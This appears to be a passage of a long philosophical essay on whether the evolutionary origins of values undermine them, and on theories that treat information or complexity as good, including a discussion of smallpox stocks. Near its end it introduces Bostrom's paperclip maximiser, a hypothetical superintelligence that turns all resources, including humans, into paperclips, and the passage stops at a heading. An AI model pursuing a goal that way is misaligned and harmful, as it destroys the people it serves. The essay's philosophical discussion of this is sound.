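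*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) provides evidence against one possible defense of the complexity claim, that any complex system will acquire such causes sooner or later. The researchers simulated small robots that pushed food to a wall and then either kept the reward or shared it among the other seven robots in their group. Each robot had a simple neural network, and 33 genes set its 33 connections. The researchers let the robots evolve for 500 generations, varying how closely related the group members were and how much a robot lost by sharing.

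When relatedness was greater than the ratio of cost to benefit, the robots evolved to share nearly all their food, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Sharing took over at a relatedness of 0.75 and a ratio of 0.25, and almost disappeared when the two values were swapped. The networks had 33 connections in both cases, so complexity cannot explain the difference, and sharing did not need much of it.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes another set of simulations, in which robots paired with their own clones evolved to help them often, while robots paired with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by chance. The robots with unrelated partners had become efficient foragers and had learned, among other things, to keep out of each other's way.

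## Darwin's bees: does the origin of our values undermine them?

The simulated robots that evolved among close relatives shared their food, and many of those that evolved among strangers kept it. If they could have thought about ethics, the first group might have believed sharing was a duty, and the second that it was foolish. Charles Darwin imagined something similar in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

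The brothers of worker bees are drones, whose only important job is to mate. In autumn the workers drive them out to die, which saves honey for the winter. Suppose that creatures as intelligent as we are had evolved to live this way. They discuss ethics, raise their young to be good, and feel ashamed if they secretly spare a brother. They are as certain that killing brothers is right as we are that it is wrong. If our ancestors had lived in hives, we would probably share their certainty. Should that make us doubt our own values?

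### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that it should if we are realists, who think that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements we make.
2. If realism is true, this influence either had nothing to do with the evaluative truth or led us towards it.
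3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken.
4. If it led us towards the truth, there should be good scientific evidence of this, but a different explanation of our judgements is better.
5. So realists must accept either a far-reaching scepticism about value or a bad scientific hypothesis.

To support the first step, Street points out that people in nearly all cultures think they have a reason to stay alive, a special obligation to their own children and a reason to help those who have helped them. They could have thought the opposite, or that they had a reason to scream at purple things. But a creature that saw danger as a reason to do something would soon have died.

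Street thinks our ancestors inherited basic feelings, like a chimpanzee's feeling that a threat to its young calls for some response, rather than judgements such as "one ought to repay favours". When humans learned to talk and reflect, these feelings influenced the judgements they made. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that circumstances often called for killing another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

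*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and the philosopher Richard Joyce rely on are credible. Street says that her argument is conditional on the rough outline of the biology being right. She also says that any good causal explanation of our values would raise the same dilemma, whether or not it is Darwinian. If we got our values mainly from our parents and priests, a realist must still explain why they would be reliable guides to the truth. This makes her argument less vulnerable to changes in biology. But a history in which people argued about their values gives the realist more material for explaining how we could have reached the truth than one in which some people simply left more descendants.

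A realist might say that natural selection had nothing to do with the evaluative truth. Street replies that our values would then be like a boat that sets out for Bermuda and is steered by the wind and tides, which could arrive only by luck. The realist may answer that we can steer by reflecting on our values and correcting them. But Street argues that we can only test some of our values against others, so if all of them are bad, the ones we use to make corrections are bad too. The thinking bees could reflect for centuries and merely become more consistent, for example by deciding that they should kill their male cousins as well as their brothers.

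The realist's other option is to say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths. Parfit once suggested that we might have evolved to respond to reasons just as giraffes evolved long necks. According to Street's rival explanation, the judgement that we should help those who help us is more like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. The judgement benefited our ancestors by getting them to do something useful, whether or not it was true.

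Street thinks her explanation is better than the realist's because it assumes less, is clearer and accounts for more. It's obvious why an animal benefits from noticing a fire or a predator, but harder to see how noticing a normative truth would help, since such truths can't physically harm anyone. Her explanation also covers the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. This tendency probably helped our ancestors, but many of us now think it has no justification, so a realist can hardly say that it evolved because it tracked a normative truth.

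### A third factor

Ice-cream sales and drownings increase together, though neither causes the other, because hot weather increases both. Some realists think a third factor of this kind connects our values with the truth, so that natural selection could have led us to true judgements without favouring them because they were true.

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, David Enoch accepts that realists must explain how we could have access to normative truths. His explanation assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection led us to value many things that promote survival, and therefore, on his account, many things that are good. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, though not one that requires God.

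Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* describes Erik Wielenberg's argument, in which the third factor is a set of mental faculties, such as reason. These faculties plausibly evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. There is wide agreement that if rights exist, having certain faculties guarantees having rights. The same faculties enable us to believe that we have rights. So if rights exist, anyone who can believe that she has them does have them, much as anyone who can wonder whether she is able to think is able to think.

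Wielenberg can use this to condemn the thinking bees, provided that their brothers can think too. Enoch's argument helps less, because the bees can adapt it. They could start from the premise that the good of the hive is what matters, observe that natural selection led them to value whatever promotes it, and conclude that they are right to kill their brothers. Each side would reject the other's premise.

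Street objects that third-factor explanations assume what is in question, because the realist relies on one of our values to show that our values are anywhere near the truth. She compares this to a woman who insists that she has won the New York lottery when she knows only that she entered. Causes might have led us to accept any of countless coherent sets of values, and the realist's only reason for thinking we got the correct one is that it seems right to us.

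A realist can reply that every ticket in a lottery has the same chance of winning, but nobody has shown that every coherent set of values is equally likely to be true. It seems much more likely that agony is bad than that it is good. Parfit added that Street was asking for the impossible. He compared her demand to being asked to show that a clock is right without making any assumptions about what time it is. We would fail, but that wouldn't show that the clock was wrong.

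Parfit is right that nobody could pass this test, and we couldn't defend our eyesight or memory either without relying on any of our faculties. But we know how people set clocks, and someone whose clock is slow will eventually miss a train, whereas the thinking bees may never run into anything that reveals it if they are wrong about their brothers. So a realist who is right about survival or rights can use a third-factor explanation to show why it is no coincidence that many of her other values are right too, but this doesn't help someone who doubts the starting premise.

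Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Darwin's theory adds nothing to the realist's problems. He argues that the realist can accept one of the two sides of Street's dilemma whether a certain normative claim is true or false. If he is right, the realist still faces the older question of how we could know whether that claim is true.

Many realists would rather start from the badness of pain than from the value of survival. Being stung to death hurts, even if the sisters doing the stinging believe it is their duty. Street replies with a dilemma about what pain is. If pain is a sensation that someone could enjoy, then a man with a broken leg might take a drug that makes him like the feeling in it. He should still let the leg heal, because he wants to walk, but it is odd to insist that the feeling itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. If instead a sensation counts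 as pain only when the creature that has it is inclined to want it to stop, Street argues, then its badness depends partly on the creature's attitude, which is what realists deny.

Realists can accept this second definition without giving up much. Nagel and Parfit seem to have thought that agony is bad partly because of how we react to it when we feel it. They denied that its badness depends on anyone's *judgement* that it is bad. On this kind of realism, a brother's agony would be bad even if he and all his sisters believed it was good. This is the most promising answer to the thinking bees so far, because the evidence against their view includes something that one of them is feeling. A sister could still admit that the pain is bad for him and ask why that gives *her* a reason to stop.

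### The coherent bee

Street avoids the dilemma by being a constructivist. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, on which a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the judgement that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. On this view, we don't have to explain how natural selection led us towards independent truths. It helped to give us our first values, and what we have reason to do depends on which of our values, including those we have acquired since, withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of the rest. So breaking a leg is bad, and it is no coincidence that we evolved to think so.

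Philosophers call Street's version Humean because it derives no particular values from reason itself. Like Hare's student with his cigarettes, a thinking bee can be wrong about her reasons. She makes a mistake if she kills her brother only because she thinks drones cause storms, or only to save honey in a year when the hive has plenty. But if her belief that she has a duty to kill him would survive full information and perfect consistency, Street has to say that she has a reason to do it.

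Street similarly accepts that an imaginary Caligula would have a reason to torture people for fun if he valued doing so above everything else and his values were perfectly coherent. To make this easier to accept, she argues that hardly any real person could meet these conditions, since even cruel people usually have other concerns that conflict with their cruelty. She adds that if we could imagine such a being in full detail, he would seem very alien and the conclusion would be less shocking. She also argues that his reason to torture people wouldn't take away anyone else's reasons to stop him.

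The first two replies work less well for the thinking bees. Caligula is a freak, but the bees are a stable society of conscientious people who love their mothers and look after the young. We can imagine them fairly easily, and their duty to kill their brothers fits well with their other values. Street can still say that we have excellent reasons to rescue the brothers and that the brothers have excellent reasons to run away. But she can't say that the sisters have overlooked a reason not to kill them.

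Many people will take this as a reason to reject her theory. Street would presumably answer that a realist would be no more able to change the sisters' minds. That's true, but whether they are mistaken is a different question from whether anyone could persuade them.

### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard is also a constructivist, but she follows Kant in thinking that reason itself commits us to some values. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues roughly as follows:

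1. We can step back from our desires, so we need reasons to act on them.
2. We get our reasons from what she calls practical identities, such as being someone's mother or a citizen of some country.
3. We could give up almost any of these identities, but we need to have some, because we are beings who cannot act without reasons.
4. So when we treat an identity as a source of reasons, we are treating our own nature as such beings as valuable. Korsgaard calls this valuing our humanity.
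5. Other people have the same nature, so we must value humanity in them as well.

The thinking bees count as human in this sense. A sister who kills her brother because she is a loyal worker treats her loyalty as a reason, and by Korsgaard's argument this commits her to valuing herself as someone who acts for reasons. Since her brother acts for reasons too, she is also committed to valuing him. So even if every bee who ever lived believed in the duty to kill brothers, that duty conflicts with something she has to accept to act at all.

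The final step, from valuing your own humanity to valuing everyone's, is the hardest. Each bee might value only her own humanity, just as every parent on a street may have to value their own child without having to value the others in the same way. Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, like the meanings of words. If somebody is tormenting you, you can ask how they would like it if you did that to them. She says they would resent it as well as dislike it, which means they think you would have a reason to stop. If you would have that reason simply because they are somebody, then they have the same reason to stop tormenting you, because you are somebody too.

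A thoroughly consistent bee might not resent being treated the same way. If her brother asked how she would like it, she could say that if she were a drone in autumn, she would think it her duty to die. She would be treating him as she believes anyone in his position should be treated. Korsgaard must show that this bee fails to value her own humanity, not just that she values it less than the hive. Street thinks nobody can show this, because acting for reasons does not by itself commit us to any particular values.

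Korsgaard also believes that animals had a good of their own long before anyone could reason. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she says that whatever is important must be important to some creature. An animal finds its way around by experiencing some things as attractive and others as threatening, so things can go well or badly from its own point of view. If ordinary drones have experiences, being thrown out of the hive is bad for them. The workers that throw them out do nothing wrong, since they can't ask whether they should.

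Korsgaard thinks we have duties to animals all the same. Many things that are good for us, such as food and freedom from pain, are good for us as animals. She argues that when we take these things to be worth pursuing, we value ourselves partly as animals, and that consistency then requires us to count other animals' good too. This is again the step from valuing something in ourselves to valuing it in others, but we plausibly have duties to animals even if her argument fails.

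### Foot's dancing bees

Philippa Foot tried to find a standard in the facts about each kind of living thing. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argues that we judge plants and animals by how their species lives. An oak with shallow roots is defective, because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective too, and so is a honeybee that finds nectar but doesn't do the dance that tells other bees where it is. Foot thinks human vices are defects of the same general kind. People can't live well together unless they can trust one another's promises, so a person who breaks promises whenever it is convenient has a defect of this kind.

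By this standard, a thinking bee who spared her brothers would be defective, like the bee that did not dance. Bees would be right to kill their brothers and we would be right not to kill ours, whatever anyone valued. Foot can therefore say that a whole society is mistaken, as long as the mistake is about what its own kind of creature needs.

But creatures that can think about their way of life can also ask whether to continue it. Suppose one bee refuses to kill. Her sisters explain that bees have always lived like this and that the hive depends on it. She could believe them and still think they should find a kinder way to get through the winter. Foot could say that asking such questions is now part of how thinking bees live, and that a good life for them, as for us, involves more than surviving and reproducing. That seems right, but once we have to decide which parts of their way of life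 are worth keeping, the facts about how they live no longer settle what they should do.

Suppose it is a natural fact that sparing brothers makes it harder for bees to live as bees do. Street would add that we still need to know why this fact is the same as the fact that sparing them is bad. Our judgements about that have an evolutionary history like our other value judgements, so the same dilemma arises again if the truth about it is independent of our attitudes.

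### Perhaps everyone is mistaken

Error theorists such as Mackie would say that we and the thinking bees are both mistaken, because killing brothers is neither objectively right nor wrong. Even if Mackie is right, we can still hate the killing.

Evolution doesn't prove that there are no moral facts. Joyce imagines discovering that you believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo only because someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe it. You would no longer have good grounds for the belief, but it wouldn't follow that he won. Similarly, if we can explain all our moral beliefs by evolution, without assuming any moral facts, we may have lost our grounds for those beliefs, but they might still be true. An error theorist therefore needs another argument, such as Mackie's argument that moral facts would be utterly unlike anything else we know about.

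### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's argument is attractive because, if it worked, the thinking bees would have to accept it or give up acting for reasons. She is a constitutivist, which means she tries to derive norms from what is essential to being an agent. In her view, to act is to make oneself into a unified agent. J. David Velleman, another constitutivist, thinks that action aims at making sense to oneself. Enoch has an objection that he thinks defeats every constitutivist theory.

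*The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein, 2015) explains the objection with Enoch's comparison to chess. You aren't playing chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent, and that aim determines which moves are correct. But if the building is about to collapse, advancing your rook may still be the correct move, yet you have no reason to make it. The aim of chess gives you reasons only if you have a reason to be playing.

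Enoch then imagines someone who agrees with everything the constitutivist says about what agency is, but who has no wish to be an agent. In a passage that Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes, this person says, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks the aim that the constitutivist thinks all agents have, and does things that are very like actions. Enoch's argument against constitutivism is then:

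1. Suppose that agents, simply by being agents, have a certain aim, and that some norm follows from it.
2. As in chess, such a norm gives someone reasons only if they have a reason to take part in the activity.
3. So it gives someone reasons only if they have a reason to be an agent and not a shmagent.
4. The norm cannot supply that reason itself, because it has no authority until the reason is in place.
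5. So at least one reason must come from somewhere else, and agency cannot be the source of all reasons.

One reply is that we can't avoid being agents. Korsgaard says we are "condemned to choice and action". Ferrero contrasts agency with chess. You can stop playing chess while you consider whether to continue, but you can't stop being an agent while you consider whether to remain one, because considering what to do is part of what agents do. A shmagent who asks for reasons and weighs the answers is therefore already an agent, and we have no question to answer from one who doesn't.

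Silverstein agrees that chess is a misleading comparison but denies that agency is inescapable, since we escape it whenever we fall asleep. We have to act to escape it deliberately, but that doesn't make it inescapable, just as having to do something in your office to leave it doesn't make the office a prison. Enoch had also pointed out that being unable to avoid something doesn't give it authority. For example, if you are falling from a great height, it makes little sense to ask whether you should be falling.

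Silverstein replies that Enoch's question could mean two things. An agent could be asking whether to remain an agent, as we do when we consider a general anaesthetic, or as a soldier does when he considers throwing himself on a grenade. That question makes sense, and the norm of agency can answer it. The norm might even require us to stop being agents, just as a law can require someone to leave the country without ceasing to be the law. Or the question could be about what reasons a shmagent has. Silverstein thinks this makes no sense, because only a being that can act for reasons can have reasons to act, so someone who is fast asleep cannot have a reason to wake up.

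*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* also argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a further reason to be an agent. This seems logically right. Not every norm can get its authority from another norm, so constitutivists are entitled to stop somewhere. Silverstein thinks they should say that to be a reason just is to be connected in the right way with the aim of agency. But that is a substantial claim about what reasons are, and it doesn't follow from the fact that only agents can ask about reasons. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch argues that the norms of agency may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have.

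The thinking bees, who plan, argue and change their minds, raise a further difficulty. Suppose a constitutivist tells them that anyone who doesn't value humanity in others is not really an agent. They could reply that they are shmagents, then, and get by well without being agents. The constitutivist could hardly tell them that they cannot ask what they have reason to do, since they ask it every day. If the constitutivist instead says that they are agents because they plan, argue and change their minds, he must explain why doing these things commits them to sparing their brothers. Adding requirements to the definition of agency makes it easier to derive ethics from it, but also makes it easier for a thoughtful creature to fall outside it.

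### Why keep yourself going?

Some philosophers try to derive values from something more basic than agency. For example, some argue that sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium produces itself. Their argument resembles the constitutivists', but it starts from what it is to be an organism rather than an agent.

Enoch's objection works better here than it did against Korsgaard. We can grant that a living thing must maintain itself to remain a living thing, and still ask why anyone should care about remaining one. Constitutivists could answer that only an agent can ask what there is reason to do. Defenders of self-maintenance can't borrow this answer, because someone can act for a reason without trying to keep himself in existence, as a soldier does when he throws himself on a grenade. The soldier has to be alive to ask whether to give up his life, but that doesn't show he must already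 want to go on living, any more than having to be in your office to ask whether to leave it shows that you must want to stay.

A bacterium can't ask the question, so the objection will never trouble it, but this doesn't help to show that it has a reason to survive. By Silverstein's standard it has no reasons of any kind, and by Korsgaard's it has no point of view from which things could go well or badly.

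The complexity claim would face the same difficulty even if its defenders could show that preserving information is part of what it is to be a complex system. A person might agree that she is such a system and still decide to burn her diaries. She might then be failing as a complex system, but that alone would not give her a reason to keep them.

Street would say that we have a reason to stay alive if we value our lives, or anything else we must be alive to do or enjoy. That explains why most of us have a strong reason to survive and why the soldier may have a stronger reason not to. Real worker bees often die defending the hive, because the barbed sting stays in a mammal's skin and tears out part of the bee's body. If a thinking bee wondered whether the hive was worth dying for, telling her that living things maintain themselves would not answer her question.

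## Proposals to treat information itself as good

Even if nothing in her own nature gives the woman who burns her diaries a reason to keep them, they might be worth keeping because they hold information, and information might be good in itself. Several writers have built ethical theories on roughly this idea, though they mean very different things by "information".

### Floridi's information ethics

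The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, starts from a kind of environmental ethics in which every living thing deserves some respect, because life is good and suffering is bad. He replaces life with existence and suffering with what he calls entropy. In his theory, stones, stars, paintings, lost civilisations and people not yet born have at least a minimal claim to respect.

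Floridi reaches this conclusion by describing everything as an informational object. If you lose a pawn, you can put a bottle top on its square and keep playing, because its colour, its position and the rules for moving it are what make it a pawn. He thinks we can describe anything as a package of data about its state, together with the operations that determine how it behaves. He doesn't claim that this is the only correct description. The same old car may be described by a collector in terms of its owners, by a mechanic in terms of its engine and by an economist in terms of its running costs. Floridi prefers the informational description for ethics because it applies to everything.

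Entropy, in his sense, is the destruction or corruption of informational objects. He calls the whole of reality, described informationally, the infosphere, and gives four laws for it:

0. Do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
1. Prevent entropy in the infosphere.
2. Remove entropy from the infosphere.
3. Promote the flourishing of informational entities, and of the whole infosphere, by preserving, cultivating and enriching their properties.

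Breaking a lower-numbered law is worse than breaking a higher-numbered one. Hardly anyone can obey all four at once, since even making soup destroys a carrot. Floridi (2009), in *Understanding Information Ethics*, accepts that some evil is unavoidable and says that our task is to outweigh it with good.

Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, uses "entropy" to mean "Non-Being, or Nothingness", and complains that critics keep missing this. He does not mean physical entropy. Practically everything we do raises the total physical entropy of the universe, so nobody could obey a law against causing it. Someone restoring a damaged fresco raises it by breathing and giving off heat, but reduces entropy in Floridi's sense. Cooling a corpse lowers the body's physical entropy without undoing the death. Floridi's entropy also differs from Shannon's. If a vandal replaced every letter of *Hamlet* with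 an "a", the Shannon entropy of the letters would fall to zero, but Floridi would say that entropy had increased.

### Mary, rocks and toxic waste

In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, Floridi defends the view that everything deserves respect by looking for the most general attributes that make something worthy of it. One of his arguments concerns Mary, a baby born brain-dead. She will never reason or feel anything, yet most of us think her body deserves some respect. He argues that rival theories cannot explain this reaction, and concludes that her body deserves respect as an informational object.

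Kenneth Himma, in *There's something about Mary*, replies that we might respect Mary's body for many other reasons, such as that she was once a potential person, that God made her, or that we care about her family. Being an informational object also cannot explain why we treat her body with more respect than a rock, since a rock is one too. Himma would rather accept that we owe nothing to a corpse than that we owe respect to rocks, nuclear weapons and merely possible things.

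Himma also argues that nobody could break Floridi's laws. He takes an informational object to be a set of propositions describing a thing, which makes it an abstract object, like a number. Smashing a vase would not destroy the propositions that describe it.

Floridi's 2008 replies to other critics suggest an answer. He says that by "informational entity" he means a structure in reality, not a description of something, and smashing a vase does destroy its structure. This is a good answer, but it makes the word "information" less important. The theory becomes the claim that it is good for structured things to exist, and we need a reason to believe this about things like gravel.

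In *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, Brey (2008) points out that a thing can deserve respect without being good in itself. We respect a flag for what it stands for, and a stranger's wedding ring for the stranger's sake. Perhaps we respect ancient monuments for similar reasons. Floridi answers that we should treat things as valuable until "proven guilty". He notes that people once saw no value in slaves or foreigners, and says we need a good reason to start hating something but not to start loving it.

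The comparison with slaves is weak, because slaves suffered and their owners had every opportunity to notice. Respect also imposes obligations. If we owe something to gravel, a road builder has to take it into account and can reasonably ask why. Tony Doyle, in *A critique of information ethics*, argues that Floridi has not shown that morality should extend beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences.

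Brey's other main objection is that the theory makes a human being no more valuable than a vat of toxic waste, since both are informational objects. Floridi replies that everything has some value, but not equal value, just as all physical things take up space without being the same size. He adds that destroying something can be a duty, as culling animals sometimes is in environmental ethics.

This reply shows that the theory does not lead to absurd conclusions about toxic waste. But Floridi gives no way to measure an informational object's value the way we can measure a physical object's size. To rank a child above the vat, he has to appeal to something else, such as the child's ability to think and feel. Brey suggests that we still respect informational objects, but for what they are worth to people, or perhaps to animals. Floridi thinks this would set ethics back by decades, because it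 puts humans at the centre again.

### Three strings of a million bits

One obvious measure is the number of bits. *Hamlet* has more of them than a shopping list, and an early version of Floridi's fourth law, in *Entropy-based Information Ethics*, included extending the quantity of information among our duties. But quantity cannot be the whole measure. Compare three strings, each a million bits long:

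- a million zeros
- the results of a million coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails
- the output of a short program that has to run for a very long time

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros. For the coin tosses, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and copies it out. We can show this by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

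By this measure, random noise contains the most information. Someone who wanted to maximise information could fill every disk in the national library with random bits.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a different measure, logical depth, in 1988. In its simplest form, the logical depth of a string is the time its shortest program takes to print it. Bennett's full definition also considers programs slightly longer than the shortest, because a few extra bits can sometimes make a program much faster. With invented but reasonable figures, the strings compare like this:

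| String | Length of shortest program | Time to print the string |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 100 bits | 1 million steps |
| Coin tosses | 1 million bits | 1 million steps |
| Output of the long computation | 1,000 bits | 1 trillion steps |

Only the third string is deep. It might look just like the coin tosses to anyone who didn't know where it came from, and there is no general method for telling such strings apart. If a program could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string, we could use it to write another program, perhaps 10,000 bits long, that went through all strings in order and printed the first whose complexity was over a million bits. This short program would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is impossible. Logical depth is not computable in general either, so a librarian with an unlabelled disk might never find out whether it was worth keeping.

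### Organised complexity

In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye nevertheless base an ethical theory on logical depth. They want principles that any intelligent being could adopt, including machines and extraterrestrials. They call what depth measures "organised complexity", and they say we should preserve it, increase it, and promote whatever preserves and increases it. For example, a mathematician increases organised complexity by proving a theorem and helps to preserve it by writing a book. Someone who funds a library protects many such books, and a government that collects taxes for libraries supports the people who fund them.

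The theory explains some common judgements well. Bennett proved that a quick process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one. If living things and works of art are deep, we cannot quickly replace them. The theory also explains why it is worse to destroy the last copy of a book than one of a hundred. Two identical copies together are hardly deeper than one, because a program that can print the book once needs only a little longer to print it twice.

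We still need a way to combine the depths of different things. Suppose one policy would give two countries depths of 9 and 1, and another would give both a depth of 4. The first policy has the higher total, 10 against 8, and the higher maximum. The second has the higher minimum and the higher product, 16 against 9. We could instead measure the depth of the two countries together, which would count anything they have in common only once. Vidal and Delahaye leave the choice open. They fairly point out that anyone who wants to maximise happiness has a similar problem.

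They have more trouble with equality. They admit that a strict application of their theory would seem to make a genius worth more than an average person. They avoid this by giving everyone equal rights, which they say fits best with democracy and makes society work better. Most of us think that an average person would have an equal right to life even if society worked better without equal rights.

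Depth also leaves out suffering. Suppose a surgeon can remove an appendix with or without anaesthetic, and the patient will heal equally well either way. The patient's organised complexity will be much the same afterwards, but the operation without anaesthetic is far worse. Vidal and Delahaye say that pleasure and pain evolved to keep us alive, and so to preserve our complexity. That may explain why we feel pain, but the patient's pain would be bad even if it protected nothing.

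Some deep things, however, seem worthless. A computer could scramble the word "cat" by a fixed rule, scramble the result, and repeat this a trillion times. If there is no shortcut, the final string is deep and would take a long time to rebuild, but nobody has any reason to want it. Vidal and Delahaye give Bitcoin's record of transactions as a practical example of the link between depth and value, because the computation behind the record makes it very hard to fake. But being hard to fake is valuable here because people want to trade without being cheated.

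Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, tries to exclude harmful complexity by directing moral agents to "perpetuate and enhance net positive deep informational artifacts and processes". Unlike Floridi, he starts from physical entropy. He defines information as "the relationship of entities in spacetime" and treats it as a kind of order, the opposite of entropy.

Order alone would be no better a measure than bits, since the string of a million zeros is perfectly orderly. Solis therefore gives intrinsic value to complex systems, and instrumental value to artefacts and processes that mean a great deal to somebody. The words "net positive" exclude systems that do more harm than good to the complex systems around them. A tumour would presumably fail this test, as would many successful armies and perhaps the human species, depending on how we weigh cities against rainforests. Both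 are complex, so Solis needs some further measure to compare cities with rainforests.

### Is it ever worse to preserve something?

Information may be worth preserving even if it is not good in itself, because we might later want something we have destroyed and be unable to get it back. Nero, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns this into an axiom that preserving possibilities "weakly dominates" eliminating them when we are radically uncertain about the future. This means that preserving them is at least as good whatever happens, and better in at least one case. If the axiom were true, we could choose to preserve possibilities without estimating how likely each future is.

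The axiom is false if preserving things costs anything. Let v be what a thing turns out to be worth and c the cost of keeping it. Keeping it gives us v − c and destroying it gives us 0, so keeping it weakly dominates only if v is never less than c. Suppose a collection of old wheat seeds costs £10,000 to store for a decade, and there is a 5% chance that it contains a gene worth £1 million to farmers. The expected benefit is £50,000, so we should keep the seeds, even though there is a 95% chance that we will waste the £10,000. If the chance were only 0.5%, the expected benefit would be £5,000 and we would do better to spend the money on something else.

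A defender could say that under radical uncertainty we have no such probabilities, but then we also cannot rule out that the thing will prove useless or disastrous.

The last stocks of smallpox virus are a real example. The more severe form of smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it, and the disease killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. A year later Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school, died of smallpox that had apparently escaped from a laboratory there. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the remaining virus, and governments have repeatedly postponed its destruction.

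Those who want to keep the virus say researchers need it to test drugs and vaccines, in case somebody has a secret stock or makes a new one. Others want to destroy it because they say researchers have already learned most of what they need, and another escape could be catastrophic. In the terms used above, v could be hugely negative. Destroying the stocks would close off some possibilities, but an epidemic would close off far more, including everything its victims would have done.

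Destroying the vials would not destroy all the information in them, because scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence. The sequence has about 186,000 letters, or 372,000 bits at two bits a letter, and would fit into a small photograph file. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA bought by mail order. Destroying the vials would therefore be a smaller loss, but it would also give people less protection.

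The theories that value information add little to this debate. Floridi can say that the virus has a minimal claim to exist and that human lives override that claim. Vidal and Delahaye can say that the virus took a very long time to evolve but destroys much deeper things. These verdicts are sensible, but people on both sides had already reached them by thinking about who might die.

Nero compares possibilities by counting them, and treats a system's information as its capacity to generate distinct futures. But a machine that scattered gravel in a different pattern for every possible result of a million coin tosses could generate 2^1,000,000 distinct futures, nearly all of them equally pointless. We would gladly give up most of them for one in which a child recovers from an illness.

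Because destruction is irreversible, we do have a reason to be careful. If waiting is easy and safe and we may soon learn more, we should usually wait before destroying something. This applies well to old seeds and unread manuscripts, but much less to anything that might escape, because keeping it is less safe.

### Will intelligent beings value information?

All of these writers recommend that we preserve something, but none of them shows that intelligent beings will naturally want to. Floridi addresses his laws to agents who may break them, and accepts that some agents are wicked. Solis tells moral agents what they should do. Nero thinks we should delegate decisions about global problems to artificial general intelligence, partly because it would be easier to give it a mathematical measure of possibilities than our vague values, but somebody would still have to give it that goal.

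The website Information Philosopher proposes that the cosmic process that formed galaxies, life and minds creates objective value. The same process produced smallpox, so we would still have to decide which of its results are good.

Vidal and Delahaye come closest to making a prediction when they suggest that organised complexity might also explain why beings value what they do. They point to our instinct for survival, our museums and our efforts to save endangered species. They concede that our tastes do not always follow complexity, since many people would rather read an airport novel than one by a Nobel prize-winner. But they think the same people might still save the prize-winner's book if they had to destroy the last copy of one or the other. If they did, it might be because they thought it was the better book rather than the more complex one.

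Intelligent beings often have practical reasons to preserve information, or to preserve other creatures they can learn from. Some also want knowledge for its own sake. Himma gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians badly wanted to settle although few people expected the answer to be useful. But he points out that wanting something for its own sake doesn't mean we owe it anything. We want happiness for its own sake, and nobody thinks we have a duty to happiness itself. Our curiosity is also selective, since hardly anyone wants to know how many grains of sugar are in each bowl in Belgium.

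People have sometimes made enormous sacrifices to preserve information. During the siege of Leningrad, several scientists at the city's seed bank starved to death rather than eat the collection. Dmitri Ivanov, who looked after the rice, died surrounded by thousands of packets of it. More recently, the Syrian war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo. In 2015 they began withdrawing duplicates they had stored in a vault on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, and used them to rebuild the collection elsewhere.

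People just as intelligent have destroyed such things. The Soviet government arrested Nikolai Vavilov, who had built up the Leningrad collection, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1992 Bosnian Serb forces shelled the national library in Sarajevo, and most of its books burned. We probably underestimate how often this has happened, because we have often forgotten the archives that didn't survive.

The same person can both destroy and preserve information. In 1562 the Spanish friar Diego de Landa burned many Maya books because he thought they were full of superstition and the devil's lies. A few years later he wrote a detailed account of Maya customs and writing, in which he noted that the burning had greatly distressed the Maya. His account helped scholars decipher the Maya script in the twentieth century.

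## The paperclip maximiser and today's language models

Landa's intelligence did not stop him from burning books. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks great intelligence could serve much stranger aims than Landa's. He imagines that a paperclip company happens to build the first superintelligence, a system far better than any human at nearly everything, and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system soon works out how to turn all available resources, including us, into paperclips, though it bears us no malice.

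### Almost any goal

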